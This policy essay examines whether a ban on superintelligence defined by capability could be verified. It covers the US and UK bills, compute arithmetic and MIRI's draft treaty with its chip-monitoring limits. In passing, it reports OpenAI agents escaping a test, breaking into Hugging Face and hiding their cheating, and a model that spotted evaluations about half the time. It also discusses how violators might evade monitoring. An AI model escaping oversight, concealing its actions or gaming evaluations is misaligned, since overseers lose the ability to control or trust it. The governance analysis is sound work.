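# Verifying a Ban on Superintelligence Defined by Capability

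## What a capability-defined ban prohibits and what verifying it would mean

Superintelligence usually means a still hypothetical AI system that would greatly outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In 2025 and 2026, campaigners and legislators in the United States and Britain proposed to prohibit it. Their proposals define the banned systems by what they can do, regardless of the resources used to build them. The legislators also want the ban to become international, because a law in one country doesn't stop anyone from building such a system in another. Verification is a problem for an international ban because each state would need good grounds to believe that the others were complying.

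### Where the texts draw the line

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement is a short public call, with no articles or penalties. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing systems that would "significantly outperform" all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former UK Defence Secretary who signed the statement, gave its two conditions for lifting the prohibition as widespread public consent and a scientific consensus that safe development is possible.

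The American proposal is a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans over a broad range of tasks, or one that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such capabilities. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

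The summary's "match or exceed" is a much lower bar than the Statement's "significantly outperform". A system that did most office work about as well as a competent employee would arguably meet the summary's standard but fall far short of the Statement's. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explained that superintelligence, in ordinary usage, lies beyond artificial general intelligence, which is also theoretical and could equal human reasoning. The summary's wording would ban both. The summary also leaves open which humans set the standard (the average adult, the trained professional, the best in the world), and an inspector would get very different answers depending on which was used.

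The phrase about easy modification closes a loophole, since a developer could otherwise stop just short of the line and cross it in an afternoon. But it also means that testing a model as it stands would not establish whether it is legal. Developers can bring out abilities that a finished model did not show before by giving it new tools, training it further on a small set of examples, or undoing the training that makes it refuse certain requests. An inspector would have to try these modifications or infer their effects from similar models. The inspector would also need a figure for "easily", in hours, money or chips, which the summary does not give.

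The bill as introduced may set a higher threshold than the summary does. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* described the banned system as one that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* described it as AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. If the bill dropped the word "match", the ban would no longer cover a system that only equals human ability.

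The British bill from Labour MP Alex Sobel instead defines superintelligence without mentioning human cognition. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, wrote the text. Under ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a system is superintelligent if it can do "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a September report on the bill by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quoted almost identical words.

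This definition compares a system's abilities with a country's defences. A program that proved theorems better than any living mathematician could therefore be lawful, while a narrower system that was exceptionally good at breaking into government networks might not be. Which systems were banned could also change whenever the police or the army improved their security. If another country copied the definition but substituted its own institutions, the two laws could ban different systems, which is awkward for a text whose supporters want it adopted worldwide. Sobel had earlier proposed a different test in an amendment to a cyber security bill. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a system had to be able to do all three of the following to be covered: "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability".

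### What has become of the bills

Sanders announced the American bill on 3 September 2026. According to The Standard, he introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, a day later. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Sanders introduced the bill on 3 September, but that day's press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls it "forthcoming legislation", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the sponsors had not yet released the full text. Both bills went to committee. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reported that they were still there after the November midterm elections, in which, by his account, the Democrats won both chambers. President Trump remains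 an obstacle, having dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that lets a backbench MP make a short case for a new law. The government declined to back it the same day, saying a ban was not the "right approach". However, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring narrower measures on national security risks. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November, but bills of this kind very rarely become law without government support. Another MP, Ben Lake, planned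 to use a Commons debate on 26 October to call for restrictions on superintelligent AI and an international agreement (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*).

Burnham shifted his position somewhat in November. On the 30th he told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching the point where it could improve itself without human direction, and promised to seek an international compact during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for that compact. One would let independent experts check how developers manage risks, but none would prohibit superintelligence.

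### Outcome, capability and input

A law can prohibit an outcome, a capability or an input. An outcome-based ban holds a developer responsible after its system has done harm. Evidence of harm is fairly easy to gather, but for superintelligence it would come too late, because the harm that the ban's sponsors fear includes the loss of any authority able to punish the developer. A capability-based ban applies earlier, when a system could do the harm or when someone sets out to build one that could. An input-based ban covers computing power, chips, data centres or particular lines of research. Officials can count many of these inputs, but the count is only a proxy for the danger that worries them.

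Sobel's bill bans a capability, which it defines by the harm a system could cause. Mondaq's legal commentary *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes the bill as defining superintelligence "by its outcomes". The definition includes harm to national security, but it covers systems that "can" cause that harm. Under the draft, a person commits the offence by working towards such a system, either intentionally or with reckless disregard of the risk, before any damage occurs and before the system exists.

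Another Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), is a pure input measure. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards, regardless of what the machines inside could do. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines the two methods. Its permanent ban depends on capability, while its temporary pause applies to systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that the head of a new federal department would adjust every year.

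ControlAI's draft is also a mixture. Alongside the ban, it would have ministers monitor or restrict three kinds of "precursor": resources, mainly computing power; skills, such as cyberattack and the manipulation of people; and "accelerants", mainly the automation of AI research, which would be an offence in itself. The rules on skills would again require measuring capability, because developers would have to take precautions against any "material" improvement, meaning one that an expert in evaluating AI would consider a meaningful increase. The American bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the capacity to deceive humans. Existing models may already have this capacity. Axios reported that when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into the company Hugging Face, they also tried to hide their cheating.

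Even proposals for capability bans rely on inputs for monitoring. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who have drafted an international agreement, take the same approach.

### How computing power becomes capability

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. A computer trains the model by repeatedly feeding it data, comparing its output with the output the developers want, and adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce the error. The data determine what there is to learn. The algorithms are the model's design and the procedure for adjusting its parameters. Compute, or computing power, limits how large the model can be and how many times its parameters can be adjusted. Data, algorithms and compute can partly substitute for one another. For example, a developer with a better algorithm can reach the same capability with less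 compute.

Inference is running a finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. It also affects capability, because many models do better when they can use more computation on a problem. The same chips can do both training and inference, so counting somebody's chips does not show whether they are training a new model or serving customers with an old one.

The unit for all this is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb puts the compute for training a language model at

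C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to produce an output for each token and about four more to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data would need about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold for the American pause. Inference takes only the two operations per parameter for each token, so a thousand-word answer from this model costs less than 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Training it takes as much arithmetic as some thirty billion such answers.

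The common measure of AI hardware is the H100, an NVIDIA chip. It performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that lower rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, and 1,000 would take nine or ten months. Analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing performance, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The conversion is rough because the ratio between two chips changes with the number format and with how much the work depends on memory.

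### Verification and who might cheat

Verification is how one party to an agreement gains justified confidence that another is keeping it. In arms control it often starts with declarations, which the other parties compare with their own intelligence and with what inspectors find on site. It can fail by missing a violation or by producing a false accusation. Enforcement is what anyone does about a violation, or threatens to do in order to deter one.

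ControlAI's draft covers both detecting violations and punishing them. Suppliers of compute would file regular returns, and inspectors could enter business premises, demand access to any AI system there and test it without letting the developer watch. The punishments are suspension notices, prison terms of up to life, and fines on companies of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

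None of this would amount to verification between states, because the inspectors answer to the Home Secretary. The ban would bind the Crown, so a secret British government project would be a crime, but the government would be inspecting itself and other governments would have to take its word for the result. The draft sets an aim for the international agreement, arrangements "adequate to provide a reasonable degree of assurance of compliance", but no method for achieving it. In arms control, the question of adequate verification is how early and how surely a violation must be detected to provide that assurance. ControlAI's founder, Miotti, is more specific in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, proposing that Western countries verify a ban through their leverage over the chips and compute that the most advanced training requires. That leverage is clearly useful for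 enforcement, since a supplier can cut off a buyer, but it is incomplete as verification because controlling a sale does not reveal what the buyer later does with the chips.

The evidence a verifier needs depends on who is cheating. A secret state project has public money, guarded sites, and a government that can turn inspectors away and punish staff who talk. Other states first have to discover that the project exists, and even if inspectors found no violations at any declared site, there could still be an undeclared one.

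A known AI company is easy to locate because it has offices, investors, customers and large data centres. The hard part is learning what its researchers and chips are doing. The company might also exceed the capability limit by accident, because developers cannot fully predict what a training run will produce. The British draft allows for this with a scheme under which companies could report unintended results without fear of prosecution. The company's home government can compel access if it wants to. If it prefers to protect the company, other states face much the same problem as with a secret state project, except that they know the location.

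A small independent group may be unknown even to its host government. It has few chips and little money and probably could not train a leading model from nothing, but it might modify one whose weights had been published or stolen. The words "can easily be modified" matter most here because they would put the original model under the ban as well, before any such group touched it. Other states could hardly look for the group themselves, so they would have to make sure that the host government was looking. Under the British draft, suppliers of compute would do most of that work. They would record each customer's identity, the amount of compute provided and, as far as they know it, the purpose, and would report any suspected offence. The inspectors' power of entry does not cover private homes.

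## The case that a capability ban cannot be verified

An inspector with the power to enter any building and test any model would still need to know what counts as a violation. Critics of the proposed bans argue that no inspector could know this, or that an inspector would find out too late to act. Some oppose any ban on superintelligence. Others want a ban that works but think it should not be defined by capability.

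### No agreed line

Sam Raus, a writing fellow at the organisation Young Voices, made the popular version of this argument in the conservative outlet Townhall in September 2026. He wrote that there is "no technical, scientific or legal definition" for deciding when a model has become superintelligent. But he offers a definition in his next sentence (models that surpass the smartest humans alive), so his objection has to be that there is no agreed test for whether a particular model meets it. He would rather use existing law to punish what AI systems do, such as fraud or hacking.

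A reply to Miotti's call for a treaty, published in Persuasion, argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, and that ranking machines against people is a mistake. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, don't settle the matter either. A model can pass the bar exam, which is largely a test of recall, without being competent to practise law. If this is right, there is no fact for an inspector to find about whether a system can "match or exceed" humans.

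The point is weaker against ControlAI's draft, whose test is whether a system could overcome the army and the police, not how intelligent it is. The American sponsors could also avoid a single scale by listing tasks and testing systems on each one. The parties to a treaty would then have to agree on the tasks, which humans to compare systems with, and the pass mark.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made a more careful argument in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate that Shapira hosted in late 2025. His opponent was the MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Ball described a system that has solved the open problems of mathematics, sped up several sciences, and become better at coding and legal reasoning than any human. He guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 and would not pose the dangers that worry Tegmark. He thought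 that any legal definition of superintelligence broad enough to cover the dangerous systems would also cover this one. In practice, he expected lawmakers to allow the next model and ban the one after it because it seemed too frightening.

Ball was discussing the harm a bad definition could do, but the kind of system he described could also cause disputes between states. A government that considers such a system harmless and very valuable will read the definition narrowly, while its rivals may read it broadly and accuse it of cheating. More access for inspectors would not end that dispute, because both sides would already know exactly what the system can do.

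The nuclear policy specialist Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, lists definitions among the lessons of nuclear verification for AI and calls them both "annoying" and "critical". Proposals short of a ban have the same difficulty. Some AI executives would prefer to "pace" development, slowing it when institutions can't keep up, but Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing means or how to implement it.

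### Compliance on paper

A supporter of a ban can make a legal version of this objection. Courts apply vague words every day, and society can absorb the mistakes. If a jury convicts someone of manslaughter when the crime was murder, the result is bad but limited. The sponsors of a superintelligence ban believe one missed case could do damage society never recovers from, so they can't accept the same rate of error.

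Vague wording also favours companies with the best lawyers. Multinational companies arrange their taxes to stop just short of evasion, and they can produce audited books to prove it. An AI company could similarly keep immaculate records of the tests its models passed while it worked towards the superintelligence that the law was meant to prevent. If the penalty is a fine, the company can budget for it. The prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act, for example, cover selling, deploying and using certain systems but not developing them, and the main sanction is a fine. ControlAI's draft is stricter because it covers development and allows prison sentences, but its definition is still vague enough for lawyers to dispute.

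The proposed remedy is to ban concrete precursors, as nuclear agreements do, though the usual examples fit that description imperfectly. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as a yardstick for how much diverted material its inspectors should be able to detect, and does not forbid states to own that much. The threshold for missiles, the ability to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, comes from an export-control arrangement among suppliers. The treaty that bans nuclear tests of any yield above zero has never entered into force. Still, each example gives officials something specific to look for, and none requires them to judge whether a weapon could end civilisation.

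The equivalents for AI are less convincing. Candidates include the ability to replicate without human help, to acquire resources on a large scale, or to deceive people systematically. These are narrower than superintelligence, and a law could prohibit them before any catastrophe, but they are still capabilities. An inspector can weigh plutonium, but deciding whether a model deceives "systematically" takes the same sort of test that the critics say is missing. Computing power is the obvious thing to count, but this legal argument treats it as a crude proxy that company lawyers would soon learn to work around. Drafters therefore have to choose between a numerical limit that measures the danger only indirectly and a more accurate description that inspectors can't measure.

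### Findings that come too late

Even if the parties agreed on a test, inspectors could not use it until there was a model to run, because developers find out what a model can do by running it. A state that wanted to cheat would first gather the chips and train the system for weeks or months. An inspector who looked only for capability would find nothing until near the end of this process. A nuclear inspector, by contrast, can notice that plutonium is missing before anyone has made a bomb from it.

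Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, and an inspector could test those. Developers can also predict the model's capabilities by extrapolating from smaller models. Both methods would give some warning, but only to an inspector who already knew about the project and had access to it.

A late finding is also hard to act on. A Foreign Affairs essay, summarised by the Bulgarian site Dnes.bg in *Късметът може да изчезне*, contrasts bomb materials, which states can track and account for, with AI models, which people can copy, transfer and adapt. If a violator has copied the finished model to other machines, closing the site where it was trained does not undo the violation. A model can also do harm before its release, as when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

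ControlAI's draft includes an offence of working towards superintelligence, which would let a British prosecutor act earlier. It would help a foreign government much less, because that government would need evidence of what the researchers intended or what risks they knew about. Spies sometimes obtain such evidence, but inspectors can't measure it.

The delay matters more if the capability arrives suddenly. If each model is only a little stronger than the last, the parties can set the limit well below the danger and treat a model that reaches it as a warning. Uncertainty about where the danger begins is then a reason to stop early. But a lower limit would not protect them if a single training run, or AI systems improving one another, could go from below the limit to dangerous capability between two inspections.

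### The sanctioned builder

Ball's other objection concerns the conditions for lifting a ban. The Statement on Superintelligence would keep the prohibition until scientists broadly agree that development can be safe. Ball argued that researchers can only find that out by building the system "to some extent" and studying it in a confined setting. The ban would forbid this, so governments would have to license someone to do it. The licensed group would hold a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, perhaps as a "global governmental cartel of some kind". Later in the debate, he said that tyranny was his worst fear, ahead of losing a race with China, and that licensing made tyranny more likely.

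The first step is the weakest, because researchers can study how to control AI on systems well short of superintelligence, and Ball's qualification ("at least big parts of it") doesn't specify how much they would need to build. A government could also keep the ban without exemptions. But if Ball is right that only building would settle the question, the scientific consensus might never come, and the ban, which its supporters present as conditional, would be permanent.

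Ball offered this mainly as a reason to dislike a ban, but it would also complicate verification. A licensed laboratory would have the chips, the staff and the half-built systems, so its host government could break out of the ban faster than anyone else. Other states would have to confirm that work there stayed within the licence, which would again require measuring capability. They would also have to accept unequal rights, as non-nuclear states do under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* describes that treaty as a deal in which the nuclear states keep their weapons and the rest get access to nuclear power. States that joined a ban on superintelligence would presumably ask for something in return too.

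### Does Tegmark's reply move the burden of proof?

Tegmark's immediate answer addressed the definition but not the monopoly. He said a law does not need to define superintelligence. Before releasing a system that "plausible experts" think might cause harm, a developer would have to convince independent experts that it would not cause specified harms. The developer might have to show that the system would not help terrorists make biological weapons and, for a very powerful system, that people could keep it under control. If the evidence was unpersuasive, the regulator would refuse permission. Tegmark said he would be happy to start by requiring only a good quantitative case that the system would not overthrow the US government.

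Tegmark's model was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and his example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness. He said a special rule against drugs that cause missing limbs would be foolish because the next drug might damage the kidneys. He claimed that thalidomide had maimed over a hundred thousand American babies, but it harmed roughly ten thousand children worldwide and very few in the United States. The true history still supports his argument, because the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey held up approval after finding the manufacturer's evidence of safety inadequate, and she didn't need a definition of the injury to do it.

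Ball replied that regulators seldom ask anyone to prove a negative. An aircraft maker shows that the turbines, among many other parts, meet technical standards, not that the plane will never crash. Tegmark countered that the builder of a nuclear reactor must calculate, before construction, that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Ball said AI is so general that he couldn't see what the equivalent statements would be, and he expected a regulator with such a wide remit to start blocking systems that threatened jobs. He said he wouldn't be particularly worried if the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he expected the justices to let the models through.

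In at least one case, Tegmark's proposal does more than rename the problem. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether its model GPT-6 Astra was safe, partly because the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. OpenAI released it anyway. This uncertainty favours the developer if the law makes officials prove that a system exceeds the limit, but under Tegmark's rule it means that the developer may not proceed.

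But the regulator still needs a definition to decide who must apply. Almost any software could cause some harm, so the regulator has to set a threshold, and "plausible experts" will disagree about it. *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that no natural line separates AI from other software, and that an AI regulator could end up covering most of both.

It is also unclear whether anyone could meet the standard. AI developers have no theory comparable to the well-understood physics that reactor engineers use in their calculations. Tegmark said that a popular method for controlling superintelligence failed 92% of the time in his group's most optimistic scenario. Scientific American published a bleaker claim, based on a 2022 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, that verifying predictions about such systems is close to impossible. If so, no developer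 of a superintelligence could pass, and the safety standard would amount to a ban. Tegmark might accept that result, since he also said that nobody should be allowed to build superintelligence before it can be controlled. But drug companies make and test a drug before they seek approval to sell it. Under a similar rule for AI, the most dangerous system would already be running in the laboratory while experts reviewed the application.

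Under an agreement between states, the burden of proof would fall only on developers who apply for a licence. A secret state project wouldn't submit a safety case, and a friendly national regulator might approve a poor one. Other governments would still have to find the unlicensed system and show that it needed a licence. That could be much easier than proving the system was superintelligent, but only if the licence requirement depended on something visible from outside, such as the number of chips. If it depended on capability, those governments would again have to establish what the system could do, with worse access to it.

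### Harder than counting warheads

In September 2026 The Economist judged that agreements to limit the training of extremely powerful AI "might prove harder" to enforce than monitoring nuclear stockpiles. The article, which the Hindustan Times ran as *Making AI safer is not impossible*, gives only a short argument for this. One proposal, to attach a monitoring device to every AI training chip sold, would take time to set up and would give people a reason to conceal chips. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, in *Economist оценил возможность ограничения развития ИИ* (2026), reported the rest of the passage: The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, thinks such monitoring is achievable with investment and research, but the technology is moving faster than its potential regulators.

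This is a cautious judgement about a system that has not been built, and the comparison is demanding. Treaties between Washington and Moscow limited missiles, bombers and deployed warheads, but never gave inspectors a count of either side's whole stockpile. The Economist was also writing about limits on training, which is an input, so its doubts apply to the method that supporters of a ban would use to avoid measuring capability.

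### What a measurable proxy would fix

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when inspectors have little that is distinctive to measure. It prohibits biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it has no standing verification system. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Disputes over commercial secrets and export controls also helped end the negotiations on inspection. A capability ban with no proxy could be even harder to verify, because a biological inspector who finds a pathogen can at least identify it.

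Nuclear test negotiators dealt with a similar verification gap by narrowing the ban. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three a year, while Washington wanted seven. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, keeps the broad aim but changes what inspectors check. It would cap the FLOP used in training and verify the cap partly by tracking AI chips. Inspectors would not have to decide whether a system was superintelligent, and they could find a violation during training. This answers most of the objection that tests are missing, much of the objection that the wording is vague,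 and, for large training runs, the objection that violations would be found too late.

A proxy would not remove the need to find hidden projects. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, even researchers who argue that a global pause is feasible accept that a small model trained on a single computer may be impossible to detect. They say that training a model well beyond the current frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. That scale makes a project easier to detect, but this advantage shrinks if costs keep falling. Overcoming Bias estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions falls roughly tenfold a year, so a job costing $100 million would cost $100,000 after three years. Training costs may not fall as fast, but any fall lets more groups reach a given capability, so inspectors have to watch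 more places. Ball's sanctioned builder would also remain a problem under any ban that made an exception for research.

Because a FLOP limit is only a proxy for capability, inspectors would have to stop harmless training runs that exceeded it and allow dangerous ones that stayed below it. A state could therefore comply fully with the agreement and still build the system the agreement is meant to prevent.

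## The case for banning the capability and checking the inputs

The researchers who drafted the most detailed ban on superintelligence would prefer to limit AI systems by what they can do, but they agree with the ban's critics that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Their ban would therefore state its aim as a capability and have inspectors check chips, training runs and research. They call computing power "an available proxy".

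Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta published this draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that is unusually pessimistic about superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, catastrophe is "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. Many of the draft's harsher provisions make sense only to someone who considers catastrophe at least a serious possibility.

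### How the draft connects the aim to the limits

Article I of the draft forbids states to develop superintelligence "by any means". States also may not permit work that "materially" advances towards it, because nobody knows which step would produce it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability that no inspector could safely test. In most cases another clause makes that test unnecessary, because if a developer exceeds the draft's training limits without authorisation, the other parties must assume it is trying to build superintelligence.

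This presumption removes a difficulty in ControlAI's bill, under which a foreign government would need evidence of what the researchers intended or knew. Under the MIRI draft, it would only have to show that the training run was too large, even if the developer just wanted a better translation program.

Scher and his co-authors argue that numerical limits prevent disputes about wording, and cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But the cap didn't prevent disputes about measurement. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded it, relying on seismic estimates that many seismologists thought were too high.

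Article I still applies to training runs below the limits, and for these the draft does fall back on judging capability. Officials could pause an approved run if the model showed worrying abilities, and they could test finished models to decide whether to lower the limits. They would use these tests mostly to adjust the rules, so a government accused of cheating on a large run could not escape by disputing the results.

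### Who would run it

The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which would govern the agreement by consensus. The stated reasons are that these two countries lead the field and that a small council can change the rules quickly. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the register of chips, coordinate monitoring and propose new limits. Its director could change a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

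An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, proposed something more like a United Nations agency. It was published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Every member state had a vote in a general conference, and a council of 15 decided most matters by majority. If the agency did not respond to a proposed training run within 30 days, the developer could go ahead. In the November draft, an American and a Chinese inspector must both give written approval at the training site. A French or Indian company would need both signatures to train even a medium-sized model, and its government would have no vote on the rules.

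The consensus rule also weakens challenge inspections, the short-notice visits to suspected sites. The Council has to approve each one, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the earlier version, a majority could have overruled them. The proposal partly compensates by having both countries run their own verification programmes with their own intelligence services, and by giving both everything the Technical Body learns, but intelligence that points to a hidden site is a poor substitute for inspecting it. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compared this arrangement to the START nuclear treaties and said he would not want to take another state "at their word".

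### The limits on training

The draft bans any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must apply in advance, submit the code, estimate the total FLOP and let officials examine the training data under supervision. The developer may use only methods on an approved list. During the run, officials can ask for saved copies of the model and order a pause. Runs below 10²² FLOP don't need permission. The Technical Body could exempt work it considers safe, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, and could let such projects exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.

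A lower ceiling, 10²³ FLOP, applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. By one estimate, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with published weights. Governments can't stop people from running copies they have already downloaded, but they have a better chance of stopping large modifications, which need much more computing power.

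The proposed limits are so low mainly because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system. Setting the limit too low would deprive the world of some useful models, a much smaller loss than the disaster that too high a limit might permit. The proposal therefore calls for a limit well below any plausible danger threshold, with a margin for better algorithms.

The resulting ceiling is lower than the compute used to train some models that companies have already released. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its reasoning model R1, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train gpt-oss-120B, whose weights it published. Training either model again would be illegal, but people could keep using existing copies. The proposal does not claim that these models are dangerous. It cites as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits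 so far below existing fleets that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships.

This reasoning supports a low limit but not 10²⁴ in particular, since the same ignorance could justify 10²³. The authors describe their numbers as guesses that need further study. The temporary pause in the American bill would start at 10²⁵, which about 30 models had passed by 2025, by MIRI's count. The authors are willing to forbid many harmless training runs because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million could agree with them about the uncertainty and still prefer to wait for evidence of danger.

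### Sixteen chips

The draft's other main number is a limit on unmonitored hardware. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep it in a declared facility open to monitoring. States would have 120 days to find these clusters, register them and bring them into the monitoring system. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely, but would still own them.

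Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a limit at that size would affect very few hobbyists, but MIRI compares the cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. If Anyone Builds It notes that 16 is twice the number the book calls clearly safe. The authors chose 16 partly because clusters get steadily harder to find as they get smaller.

The connection between this rule and the training limits comes down to simple arithmetic. At 40% of their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, sixteen H100s manage

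16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

At that rate they need about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to reach 10²² FLOP. To reach 10²⁴ they need a hundred times as long, about five years. The authors' own figures are 7.3 days and two years, because they assume a less precise number format that doubles the chip's speed, and 50% utilisation. The same calculation at 40% gives these times for larger clusters:

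| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

Inspectors can't measure the total FLOP of a training run from outside a building, but they can count chips. The total is the combined speed of the chips multiplied by the time they run. The draft limits the speed of unmonitored clusters, so a run over the FLOP limit would take so long on one of them that few people would attempt it. Inspectors can then concentrate on larger clusters. Without the limit on unmonitored clusters, inspectors would have to guess what every cluster in the world had done over the past few years, and without the FLOP limit, they would have no rule for what monitored clusters may do.

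The two rules fit together less well at the lower thresholds. Sixteen unregistered chips can pass 10²² FLOP in under three weeks, so a small group could do training that needs approval without giving inspectors a reason to visit. The authors accept this because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. The limit of 10²³ FLOP on modifying existing models is more vulnerable. Sixteen chips would reach it in six months, or in ten weeks on the authors' assumptions, so a group could download a strong published model and exceed the limit on a cluster it never had to declare.

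Large sites have the opposite problem, because a data centre with 100,000 chips could finish a forbidden run within a day. Monthly inspections would be too infrequent, so the draft requires continuous monitoring of declared clusters. If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off.

A violator might also split a large training run among small clusters. If ten groups of 16 chips could train one model together efficiently, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months. The draft treats clusters as one if they work together or are linked by fast connections. It also bans research into training methods that would make this practical, so the 16-chip rule depends partly on enforcing that research ban.

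### Restrictions on research

Besides those distributed methods, the draft restricts the manufacture of AI chips, the design of faster or more efficient ones, and research into better ways of training general-purpose AI. Better training methods would weaken the FLOP limit, and more efficient chips would make a data centre easier to hide because they would use less electricity.

The Technical Body would sort restricted research into two classes. Governments would monitor "controlled" research and stop "prohibited" research, including funding, teaching or publishing it. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities. The paper admits that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but argues for an exception here because a limit on computing power alone would still let capability rise through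 better algorithms.

This part of the draft again uses vague language about capability. It restricts methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", and officials would have to judge what counts as significant before anyone had used the method at scale. A new training technique may look like a minor improvement in a small experiment and turn out to be a large one later. The draft addresses this by letting the Technical Body revise the categories, subject to the Council's veto. This makes the rules flexible but gives researchers little certainty about what they may study.

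### From questions to sabotage

A state that suspects a violation would first ask for an explanation. The accused state would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the Executive Council could investigate and order an inspection. If the Council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

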